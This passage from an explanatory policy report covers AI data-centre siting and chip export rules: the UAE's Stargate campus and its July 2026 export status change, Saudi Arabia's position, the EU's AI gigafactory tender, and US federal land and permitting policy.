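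Construction moved faster than the paperwork. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala, had promised the first 200 megawatts for that quarter. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. Epoch AI, which tracks the site by satellite, expected the first two buildings to be running by December 2026 at a cost of $7.6 billion. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December that both were complete.

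A data centre may be built before its chips arrive. According to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the Emirati embassy in Washington announced in June 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE, but did not say how many. Just Security found that G42 had received only this batch before the rules changed in July, and nobody has published a count of the chips now running at Stargate UAE.

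Epoch AI expects both buildings to hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents if the operators fill them. That would be about 1.5% of the world's stock in mid-2026 and enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in roughly two months. The UAE would become one of the few countries outside the United States and China to host a site of frontier size. The other 4.8 gigawatts are much less certain. Epoch AI had seen no construction beyond the first two buildings as of November 2025, and The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the government is revising its plan for the campus because of the war with Iran.

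### The rule of July 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups with different export rules. On 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which are for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into group A:5, which includes close American allies in Europe and Asia. The rule appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

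That move alone would have opened the whole country to American chips. At the time, BIS enforced its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and against companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A country that moved from D:4 to A:5 would normally no longer be subject to the requirement.

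BIS therefore wrote an exception into the rule. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, or to move them between holders there, unless the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities. The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets exporters ship other sensitive goods without individual licences under certain conditions.

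| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under STA? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Does not extend to state-owned companies, contractors or grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
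| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm | No | No | BIS intends to review its chip applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | No | Can ask BIS for approval |

The rule limits who can receive chips and where, but not how many an approved entity can import. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) warns exporters to check every end user against the list, not only the company that pays. The approval also covers only shipments to or within the UAE, so G42 cannot use it to equip a data centre in another country.

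A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. The secretary consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in this decision.

The rule's most unusual feature is its 6 April deadline, by which BIS says G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply again to keep their approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean incorporation in the United States, a headquarters there or majority American ownership. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal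 report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to Americans, which is well short of a majority.

Becoming an American company may not be enough for G42 to keep its approval. Under a note to the list, the approval lapses on that date unless BIS publishes a notice, and the note makes no exception for a company that has become American.

### How much oversight is left?

Just Security argues that, with the rule, the administration has abandoned American oversight of technology transfers to the UAE and given G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, takes the opposite view and has called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Morgan Lewis describes a narrower change that gives access to named entities, while the UAE otherwise remains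 under export controls.

Morgan Lewis is right about the text. In July 2026, a German company without a Chinese parent could import advanced chips freely, but an Emirati company outside the list could not. Just Security is largely right about the main buyers, however. The UAE government, G42 and eight American technology companies account for nearly all the large AI projects in the country, and the US government no longer reviews each shipment to them.

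The security conditions, including reporting duties and limits on Chinese customers, were attached to the licences, so a company that needs no licence for new chips does not have to meet them. The change probably also applies to chips that were already in the country, because Section 750.7(i) of the export regulations releases exporters and foreign recipients from licence conditions once the same goods could be shipped without a licence. G42 may well keep its security systems because it wants BIS to approve it again, but it would be doing so by choice.

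Approved exports are still subject to the controls in part 744 of the regulations, which depend on who uses an item and for what purpose. These cover weapons programmes, military intelligence and organisations on American blacklists. An exporter still breaks the law by shipping chips to a buyer it knows intends to pass them to a forbidden user. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. However, enforcement depends on someone learning about a violation, and the lapsed reports were one of the main ways Washington could do so.

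Just Security's warning about Chinese customers has become less pressing. In July the rule removed licence limits on Chinese companies that rent chips in the UAE over a network, but in November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies based in China. The November rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS put this control in part 744, so G42's approval does not exempt the company from it.

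The November rule also complicates the July one by rescinding the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had relied on to control exports of the most powerful chips to unapproved buyers in the UAE. The requirement for less powerful AI chips is more secure, because it names the UAE directly. Whether an unlisted Emirati company still needs a licence for the most powerful chips depends on the wording that replaced the worldwide requirement.

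### Saudi Arabia's weaker position

Saudi Arabia announced ambitions on a similar scale but has received much less. Humain spoke of 600,000 chips over three years, but its November 2025 authorisation covered about 6% of that. At least some Blackwell chips arrived in December, and some government services are reportedly using them. In May 2026 Humain's executives described large plans on a well-known Saudi podcast but gave few details, and some people mocked them online.

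The July rule did not help Humain, because Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4. Humain still has to apply for licences, and Commerce can attach conditions to each one like those that have lapsed for G42. Washington therefore has more detailed control over a small Saudi programme than over a large Emirati one. American companies that build in Saudi Arabia also need licences, whereas OpenAI or Microsoft can ship chips to Abu Dhabi without them.

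The UAE's better terms have more to do with politics than with any technical test of security. BIS justified the country's promotion by citing its support in the war with Iran, its trade and investment ties, and its own export controls. Just Security doubts that the United States can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects both to ask for the same terms. Morgan Lewis also thinks the rule will serve as a template for other partners. Each new country given these terms would reduce the number of shipments that American officials examine in advance.

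Saudi priorities may also be shifting. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to talk more about using AI than about training new models. The oil company Saudi Aramco is working with IBM on industrial applications, which need far less compute than a frontier training run.

### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia has also considered offering foreign customers a data embassy, which is a data centre on its soil that operates under another country's law. The UAE's chip deals do not include one. Estonia agreed the first data embassy with Luxembourg in 2017, so that its government records would survive an invasion or cyberattack at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian section of the data centre without Estonia's permission, much as with a diplomatic embassy.

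Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would extend the idea to commercial computing. Under the draft, a foreign government could have a "private hub" for its exclusive use. A company could run an "extended hub" under the law of a foreign state that had signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia could hold a customer's data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had designated, and Saudi courts would help enforce orders from that state's courts.

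Consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, and it is unclear whether the draft has since become law, so its three kinds of hub are best read as a proposal.

The idea reverses the usual aim of sovereign compute, because Saudi Arabia would give up part of its legal authority to attract customers who do not want their data under Saudi law. The Saudi government would still control the land, electricity supply and border, so a foreign customer would rely on it to keep its word in a crisis.

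A data embassy would not exempt anyone from American chip rules either. Those rules depend on the hardware and where it is sent, whichever country's law governs the data. An American operator would also remain subject to American law. For such a company, the embassy would mainly remove a competing Saudi claim over its customers' data.

### Do the deals bind the Gulf to Washington?

The United States arguably kept leverage over the UAE, which is filling its largest AI site with American chips. G42 will have to keep buying chips as these age, and a turn towards China would put its supply at risk. American companies will operate most of the campus, and the UAE has promised to invest large sums in data centres in the United States. If G42 becomes an American company, the United States would also gain authority over it as its home state.

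Just Security accepts that closer ties might secure American influence over an important country, but objects that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange for the July rule and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It is also concerned about the theft of model weights, because American officials now have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf than before. It expects the rule to give the UAE more say over American AI policy.

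Emirati and Saudi investors have also backed French AI and quantum computing. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris that serves the AI developer Mistral, and Aramco has invested in the quantum computing company Pasqal. These investments suggest that Gulf states do not want to depend on the United States alone, though neither gives them an alternative supply of frontier AI chips.

Private money makes it harder to judge what Washington was bargaining for. The November 2025 approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Donald Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. MGX, the firm that BIS singled out for favourable review, used the same venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth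 Warren attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. None of this proves that the payments bought the policy, but it makes the policy easier for a later administration to attack and reverse.

The United States still has leverage over the UAE, but it is cruder than before. Under the old system, officials could delay a shipment, shrink it or attach another condition, and they did so for more than a year without an open quarrel. Now they can take G42 off the list or let its approval expire in April 2027. Either step would stop new chips but not recover those already delivered, and it would publicly rebuke a military partner. Officials will be reluctant to threaten that over a missing report or a doubtful customer, the kinds of problem that licence conditions used to handle.

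## What does the European Union require of an AI gigafactory?

An AI gigafactory is a very large AI data centre in the European Union (EU). An industry-led consortium builds and runs it, and public authorities commit in advance to buying part of its computing time. The EU plans up to seven. It lacks large sites run by European operators, but it does not have to bargain for advanced American chips as the UAE did, because European companies can already import them.

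The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which took effect in January. It assigns site selection to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and run shared supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) contains the detailed terms of the competition, which opened on 30 July 2026.

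### Two classes of site

A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of the EU's "AI factories", which are smaller, publicly supported computing centres. EuroHPC JU used JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 H100-equivalents, as its benchmark and set minimum sizes for two classes of gigafactory, each of which grows in two phases.

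| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU purchase per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchase per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
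| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

In its first phase, a medium site would be barely larger than JUPITER. At 40% utilisation, the first-phase site would need about 19 months to repeat the Grok 4 training run, while a full-size large site could do it in under five. If every consortium builds only the minimum, the seven together will have 600,000 H100-equivalents and 930 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic has more of both. Consortia can build as much as they like above the minimum, but the EU will not pay them more for it.

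The real capacity could be smaller still, because of how EuroHPC JU converts other chips into H100 equivalents. It uses fixed scores for some chips and a formula for the rest. The formula combines a chip's memory bandwidth with its arithmetic speed at several levels of precision, and gives 22.5% of the weight to 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. A chip that matched the H100 in every other way, but could do 4-bit floating-point arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed, would score about 1.4. If the fixed scores follow the same method, 75,000 H100 equivalents of such chips would match only about 53,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, the basis that Epoch AI uses. Low precision is useful for inference but less so for training, so the official size of a gigafactory may overstate what it can train.

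### Paying for computing time in advance

The regulation allows the EU to support a gigafactory in two ways. It can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure and own that part of the hardware for at least five years, or it can guarantee to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC JU chose the second option, so the EU will be an anchor customer that owns none of the chips, and the consortium has to raise the money to build.

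After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to open the site and pass a technical audit. Public payments start only after the site passes the audit and continue for five years. This avoids one of the problems in China's programme, where local subsidies rewarded building data centres whether or not anyone used them. A European consortium that finds no other customers will still receive the public payments, but they cover too little of the cost to make the project profitable.

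The 17% applies to chips, storage, networking, racks, cooling and basic software. It excludes the building, the site's general utilities and all running costs. Participating countries must at least match the EU's purchase, so public buyers will normally commit no more than the equivalent of 34% of the hardware cost. The amount of computing time this buys depends on the prices in the winning bid.

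The 17% cap may keep some sites from receiving the maximum payment. A large gigafactory would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure to receive the full €1 billion that the EU offers over both phases. EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so a consortium that builds close to the minimum would receive less than €1 billion.

Officials describe the programme as a €30 billion investment, of which €20 billion would come from private investors and €10 billion from EU and national budgets. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. National matching funds bring the secure public money to around €2 billion, or 7% of the €30 billion. The EU's remaining €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states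 have yet to agree.

That later money is meant to pay for the second phase. Once the money is available, a consortium has 12 months to expand to full size. If the next budget provides less than planned, the EU could be left with seven sites of 25,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, none of which would meet its definition of a gigafactory.

The public buyers will receive both access to machines and finished services. The first contracts allocate half of the computing time at medium sites and 60% at large ones to managed platforms on which developers train and adapt models. The rest goes to ready-made AI services for users such as small companies and public administrations. These services can include commercial models.

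The EU can decide who uses its share. Access is free for public bodies and for smaller companies' innovation projects, and EuroHPC JU can also give computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. But a large training run needs many chips at once, and the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide them as a single block. The arrangement suits giving many users some compute better than training one frontier model.

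### Who chooses the location

Consortia propose the locations of gigafactories in the EU, whereas in China the government marked out clusters and then steered companies towards them. A bid is eligible only if the host member state has sent a formal letter committing money to a gigafactory on its territory, which rules out even good sites in countries that will not pay. Several countries can share the cost. For example, one might contribute €120 million and another €80 million to the first phase of a large site.

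A gigafactory may span several sites in one or more countries. At full size, at least one site must have 75,000 H100-equivalents, and fast networks must connect the sites so that they work as one facility. A bid with 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another would qualify for the large class. EuroHPC JU favours cross-border bids that serve more national industries and research communities, although splitting the chips makes it harder to use them all for one training run.

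The physical qualities of a site have little effect on the ranking. Land, permits and natural hazards together count for 8 of the 100 points for technical quality, and the power supply counts for another 8. Technical quality is 40% of the overall quality score, so location and power make up 6.4% of it. EuroHPC JU then combines the overall score with ratings for scale and price. A bid must still earn at least 5 of the 8 points for the site and 5 of the 8 for power, which rules out a site with poor access to electricity.

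National funding has already delayed the competition. The regulation required member states to make their funding commitments before the competition opened. The original deadline for both classes was 12 November, but on 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit commitments. The deadline for large sites had already moved to 3 December and did not change again.

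### Known bidders and the award date

No list of bids for the large class had been published by the deadline. Several groups had announced plans to bid for a gigafactory, but it is unclear which of them chose that class.

The most detailed plan is for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory. Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda intend to link sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). They had not chosen the Swedish site by mid-November. In September, a Spanish group including Telefónica, the construction company ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government was far from meeting the EU's deadlines, according to *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026). Polarise (2026), a cloud company in Düsseldorf, said in August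 that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

Deutsche Telekom, one of Germany's likeliest gigafactory operators, has been more cautious. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that its chief executive, Tim Höttges, set conditions for taking part because the tender gave too little prospect of keeping a gigafactory busy. Germany clearly has demand for AI compute on a smaller scale. Telekom sold out the first stage of its AI data centre in Munich and is doubling the number of chips there, which will bring the site to 20 megawatts, a sixth of what a medium gigafactory needs.

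In July, before the deadlines moved, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected time for selecting the winners. Winners in the large class could still be selected then, but bids for medium sites do not close until February, so those awards will probably come later. If contracts are signed in mid-2027, the sites would open by the end of 2028.

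### Who has to be European

Every bid must name a coordinator, which leads the project and signs the contract. The coordinator must be incorporated in a member state and controlled by EU owners. Officials check control by tracing ownership through every layer to the ultimate owners and by looking for other forms of influence, such as veto rights, board appointments and financial ties. The local subsidiary of an American cloud company would not qualify as coordinator.

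A second role is that of the hosting entity, which operates the site. The eligibility conditions require this entity to be established in a member state and to keep the facilities there, but do not apply the same ownership test. A foreign-owned subsidiary could qualify in principle, but it would struggle to satisfy the evaluators, who also assess whether foreign law could give outsiders access to the infrastructure. An American parent company, for example, would be subject to the CLOUD Act.

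Other consortium members can come from a much wider group of countries. The July list included the United States, the UAE, Qatar, India and Japan, but not China or Saudi Arabia. EuroHPC JU justifies this by saying that the EU market may not supply everything a gigafactory needs.

Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must run an AI gigafactory's essential systems from inside the EU, including system administration, maintenance and disaster recovery. The coordinator and the hosting entity cannot subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. The site's operating data, including logs, must stay in the EU under the jurisdiction of a member state.

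Officials reject a bid outright if its coordinator, location or planned size breaks the rules, but they assess data governance, operational control and user screening mainly by awarding points. A bid must score at least 35 out of 60 for "EU added value", which includes strategic autonomy, so a consortium can fall well short of full marks on sovereignty and still win.

Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, with representatives from the European Commission and the countries that fund the site. The consortium manages daily operations, but needs the body's approval in advance for three kinds of decision:

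- giving access to users from outside the EU who might raise concerns about its security, autonomy or strategic interests;
- making major changes to the site's finances, ownership or legal structure, including moving critical assets out of the EU;
- significantly changing the site's strategic purpose.

The EU can approve or reject foreign users of a gigafactory, a power that a host state does not usually have over a private data centre. The Council of the European Union also made users from outside the EU meet the same eligibility conditions as consortium members, which would probably exclude most Chinese companies.

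The body monitors which types of user have access to the site but does not approve individual training runs. The hosting entity must send EuroHPC JU an annual audit report and data on how the EU's own share was used. The rules in Xiamen, China, require far more detail. The EU's AI Act places the duties concerning the models themselves on developers.

### The exception for anchor customers

The strictest conditions do not cover all of a gigafactory's capacity. EuroHPC JU allows consortia to sign up anchor customers from around the world, and specifically mentions hyperscalers. An anchor customer can keep control over the capacity it rents and the services it sells using that capacity, which may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. If Microsoft rented half of a gigafactory, the European operator would still run the underlying infrastructure, but Microsoft could run its own cloud on its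 half and manage its customers' data under its own arrangements.

User screening still applies to the whole site "without exception", so the consortium must screen the final users of Microsoft's half too. The governance body must also approve any foreign user who might raise concerns. Microsoft would hold the customer accounts, so the consortium could enforce the rule only if Microsoft shared its users' identities, or screened them itself and let someone check the screening. EuroHPC JU leaves bidders to propose how this would work.

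Open Future, which campaigns for digital technology in the public interest, criticises the exception in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). It argues that the customers most able to make such large sites profitable are the American companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also objects that, by building very large sites before European demand exists, the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will need this kind of computing, and is steering them towards it.

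EuroHPC JU defends the exception as a way to make gigafactories viable in their early years. Public buyers cover only a small part of the cost, so a consortium needs other large customers before it can raise several billion euros. Specialised cloud providers can also help get a site running sooner. In return, bidders must present a time-bound plan for bringing in a wider range of European users.

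Open Future is right that this creates a conflict, and Höttges's doubts about utilisation suggest the conflict will be hard to avoid. The likely alternative, though, is that American companies build their own sites in Europe, as they already do. Compared with that, a gigafactory with an American tenant would give the EU a European-controlled coordinator, a say over foreign users and a guaranteed share of computing time. But public guarantees would also help finance capacity for companies that compete with European cloud providers.

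The clause creating the exception sets no limit on how much of a site anchor customers can rent, so much depends on how quickly the European share grows. EuroHPC JU will assess each consortium's plan for diversifying, but a company with a profitable long-term American tenant would have little commercial reason to replace that tenant.

### American chips in European sites

Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that a gigafactory's chips will almost certainly be American, even if its operator is European. EuroHPC JU asks consortia for the latest processors and rewards bids that have them. It also encourages bidders to consider European chips by the second phase, but lets them judge whether those chips are ready.

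The software requirements are firmer. EuroHPC JU expects each site to run European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening, with as much open-source code as possible. This would make it easier for the operator to change suppliers and would reduce its dependence on American software companies, but it would not provide another source of advanced chips.

A gigafactory can't be fully independent of foreign law while it relies on American hardware. European ownership and storing data in Europe can limit what a foreign court can obtain from the operator, but the United States can still restrict future hardware deliveries. It could also object to a Chinese customer under its November 2026 rule on remote access, even if the public governance body approved that customer.

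This dependence will continue after the first purchase. A site that opens in late 2028 will receive public payments until late 2033. If its chips are new when it opens and age at the median rate Epoch AI found, the consortium would have to replace them around 2032 to stay near the frontier, before its first public contract ended.

The EU is trying to reduce this risk by cooperating with the United States and by buying collectively. In June 2026 the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration, joining an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). EuroHPC JU can also negotiate framework contracts for AI processors that all the consortia may use. Seven sites would have a stronger bargaining position buying together than separately.

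### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would extend beyond the seven gigafactories to the wider data-centre market. When the Commission announced the plan in April 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It wanted to speed up permits for efficient data centres and make it easier for them to get land and energy. It also planned a common policy for how public authorities buy cloud services.

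These measures could influence where data centres are built in ways that the gigafactory programme cannot. EuroHPC JU can choose between bids, but it cannot grant a building permit or a grid connection. Faster approvals would help any company that wanted to build, including one that received no public money and accepted none of the gigafactory conditions.

More capacity would not necessarily mean more European control. According to the Commission's impact assessment, which Open Future cites, data-centre owners often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. Quicker permits would probably produce more data centres for the same three companies, unless public purchasing rules also brought European cloud providers enough customers to fill the new space.

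## How does the United States influence where compute is built at home and abroad?

The United States hosts more AI compute than any other country, and companies picked almost all of the sites. The federal government influences siting at home by offering federal land and trying to speed up permits, and abroad by deciding who can receive American chips. It has no equivalent of China's eight hubs or the EU's competition for gigafactories. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's conditions on models trained on federal land and limits on how much compute companies could place overseas.

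### Federal land with conditions attached

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), to lease federal land for AI data centres. The Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites, hold a competition and announce winners by the end of June. The winners would own the buildings and machines, and the government would keep the land.

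Biden wanted these sites for frontier training. Each had to be capable of producing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art, and applicants had to describe the training they planned to do there. So far as the two departments judged it consistent with national security or the public interest, the leases would require companies to:

- let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute evaluate models that they developed, ran or stored at the site;
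- take part in regular national-security assessments of models developed there, and offer the government access to them on terms no worse than market rates;
- follow federal security standards, including for protecting model weights;
- report their investors, and limit the role of any that the government considered a security risk;
- secure enough new clean power to match the site's electricity use hour by hour;
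- pay market rent, as well as the cost of environmental reviews, transmission lines and the site's eventual removal.

These terms would have given the government more than a host state's usual powers. It could have obtained access to models by contract, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But the terms applied only to companies that wanted federal land, so a developer that disliked them could build on private land instead. They might have worked best where a federal site offered something scarce, such as a quick connection to the grid.

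President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before the departments had leased any land under it. The federal government has since sought access to unreleased models directly from developers, wherever they train them.

### The permitting order

Trump's replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), keeps the offer of federal land but drops the earlier conditions on models, investors and clean power. It also covers projects on private land. A data centre qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or if it protects national security. Four cabinet secretaries can also designate projects that meet none of these tests. At the New Carlisle site's ratio of chips to power, 100 megawatts supports about 64,000 H100-equivalents, so the order covers data centres much smaller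 than those at the frontier.

Most of the order concerns environmental review. Trump told agencies to identify types of work that normally have no significant environmental effect, so they could exempt qualifying projects from a full review. Federal loans or grants that cover less than half of a project's cost would not normally trigger a review. Wildlife officials would assess common construction activities once for the next ten years instead of separately for each project. The Environmental Protection Agency would revise its air and water rules and find contaminated land that developers could reuse.

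In the order, Trump also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments. Such commitments could make the government an anchor customer, as in the EU's programme, but he set no amount.

A president can speed up federal permitting, but state and local authorities control zoning, property taxes and many of the decisions about electricity supply. They answer to voters who increasingly dislike data centres. A University of Pennsylvania poll in August 2026 found that about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

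### Which federal sites have advanced?

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and then invited developers to four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The largest project so far is at a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The Army has offered land separately.

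| Site | Developer | Planned size | Main terms | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI to rent about 8 gigawatts for 20 years | Terms with the county still under discussion in November 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Private funding; new power capacity to exceed the campus's needs | Developer chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
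| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Phased lease; 2 gigawatts of on-site power | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | 50-year lease; share of compute for the Army | Exclusive negotiations announced in March 2026; opening planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | 50-year lease; share of compute for the Army | Exclusive negotiations announced in March 2026; opening planned for fiscal 2029 |
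| Nine more Army bases | Not yet chosen | Varies by base | 25-year leases; bidders must build power plants | Bids due by 18 January 2027 |

The "federal" project at Portsmouth is only loosely tied to federal land. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reports that SB Energy's permit applications identify just over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant for data centres and power stations. The company has options to buy that land. SB Energy would own and run the data centres, while Nvidia would supply the hardware, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and support its credit. The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, would draw mainly on the existing grid, and SB Energy plans more than 9 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for the rest.

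Local government also has a say there. Pike County (2026) published proposed terms on 18 November and asked residents to comment before it reached a final agreement. Up to 17 buildings would each be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion in exchange. About $120 million of that would be due by September 2029, even if no building was running. The rest would depend on how many buildings the company completed.

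At Paducah, Brookfield would develop and operate the data centre, and NextEra would own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. As of July, the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator. At Savannah River, Amentum plans to start with gas and move to advanced nuclear power later. Biden's order would have required clean power from the start.

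The Army conditionally selected Carlyle, an investment firm, for Fort Bliss and CyrusOne, a data-centre company backed by funds from KKR and BlackRock, for Dugway (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The leases are for 50 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). The Air Force has also invited proposals for several bases, but most of the later military projects had no contract when Li Jia reviewed them in Wallstreetcn's *以土地换算力* ("Land for compute", 2026).

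### What does the government gain as landlord?

The Army will receive a dedicated share of each data centre's capacity in exchange for the lease, to use for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). Li describes the arrangement as land for compute. The developers pay nothing for the land but cover all the costs of building, running and dismantling the site. They must also supply their own power and offset their water use.

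The two sites would cost about $2 billion each, which would buy roughly 60 megawatts at the Abilene site's cost per gigawatt. If the Army received a tenth of such a site, it would have around 4,000 H100-equivalents. These could run many military applications but would be far too few for frontier training.

Development on the nine bases offered in November would give the Army a more reliable electricity supply. The Army will reject any bid for a data centre without a power plant, but it will consider a bid for a power plant alone. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

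The Energy Department's gains are mostly economic. At Paducah, it expects jobs, tax revenue, surplus electricity for the regional grid, and a new use for land that needs cleaning up. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the cleanup will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. The department's announcement does not list a share of the compute or a right to evaluate models among the benefits.

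The departments could still negotiate such rights where they have not signed a lease. Their bargaining position will weaken once a developer has signed a long lease and spent billions of dollars. The government could then regulate the site like any other, but it would have given up its easiest chance to obtain extra rights by contract.

### Most compute is on private land

In late 2026, almost all of America's AI compute is on land that companies chose, apart from supercomputers at the government's own laboratories. The sites at Abilene, New Carlisle and Memphis are all private developments. Of the new federal sites, Fort Bliss has the earliest announced opening date, in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even if its $2 billion budget excludes chips and so pays for perhaps 200 megawatts, the site would account for no more than 1% of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected nationwide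 by late 2027.

Federal land could matter more in the 2030s. The projects at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River would together provide 12.8 gigawatts if their developers finished them. But 10 of those are at Portsmouth, where much of the building may be on private land. For now, the government has more influence over how fast data centres are built than over where.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

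Abroad, the United States can influence where compute is built by withholding chips. In January 2025 BIS, the bureau that licenses chip exports, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would need a licence or an exception to send the most advanced chips to any country. The rule sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers.

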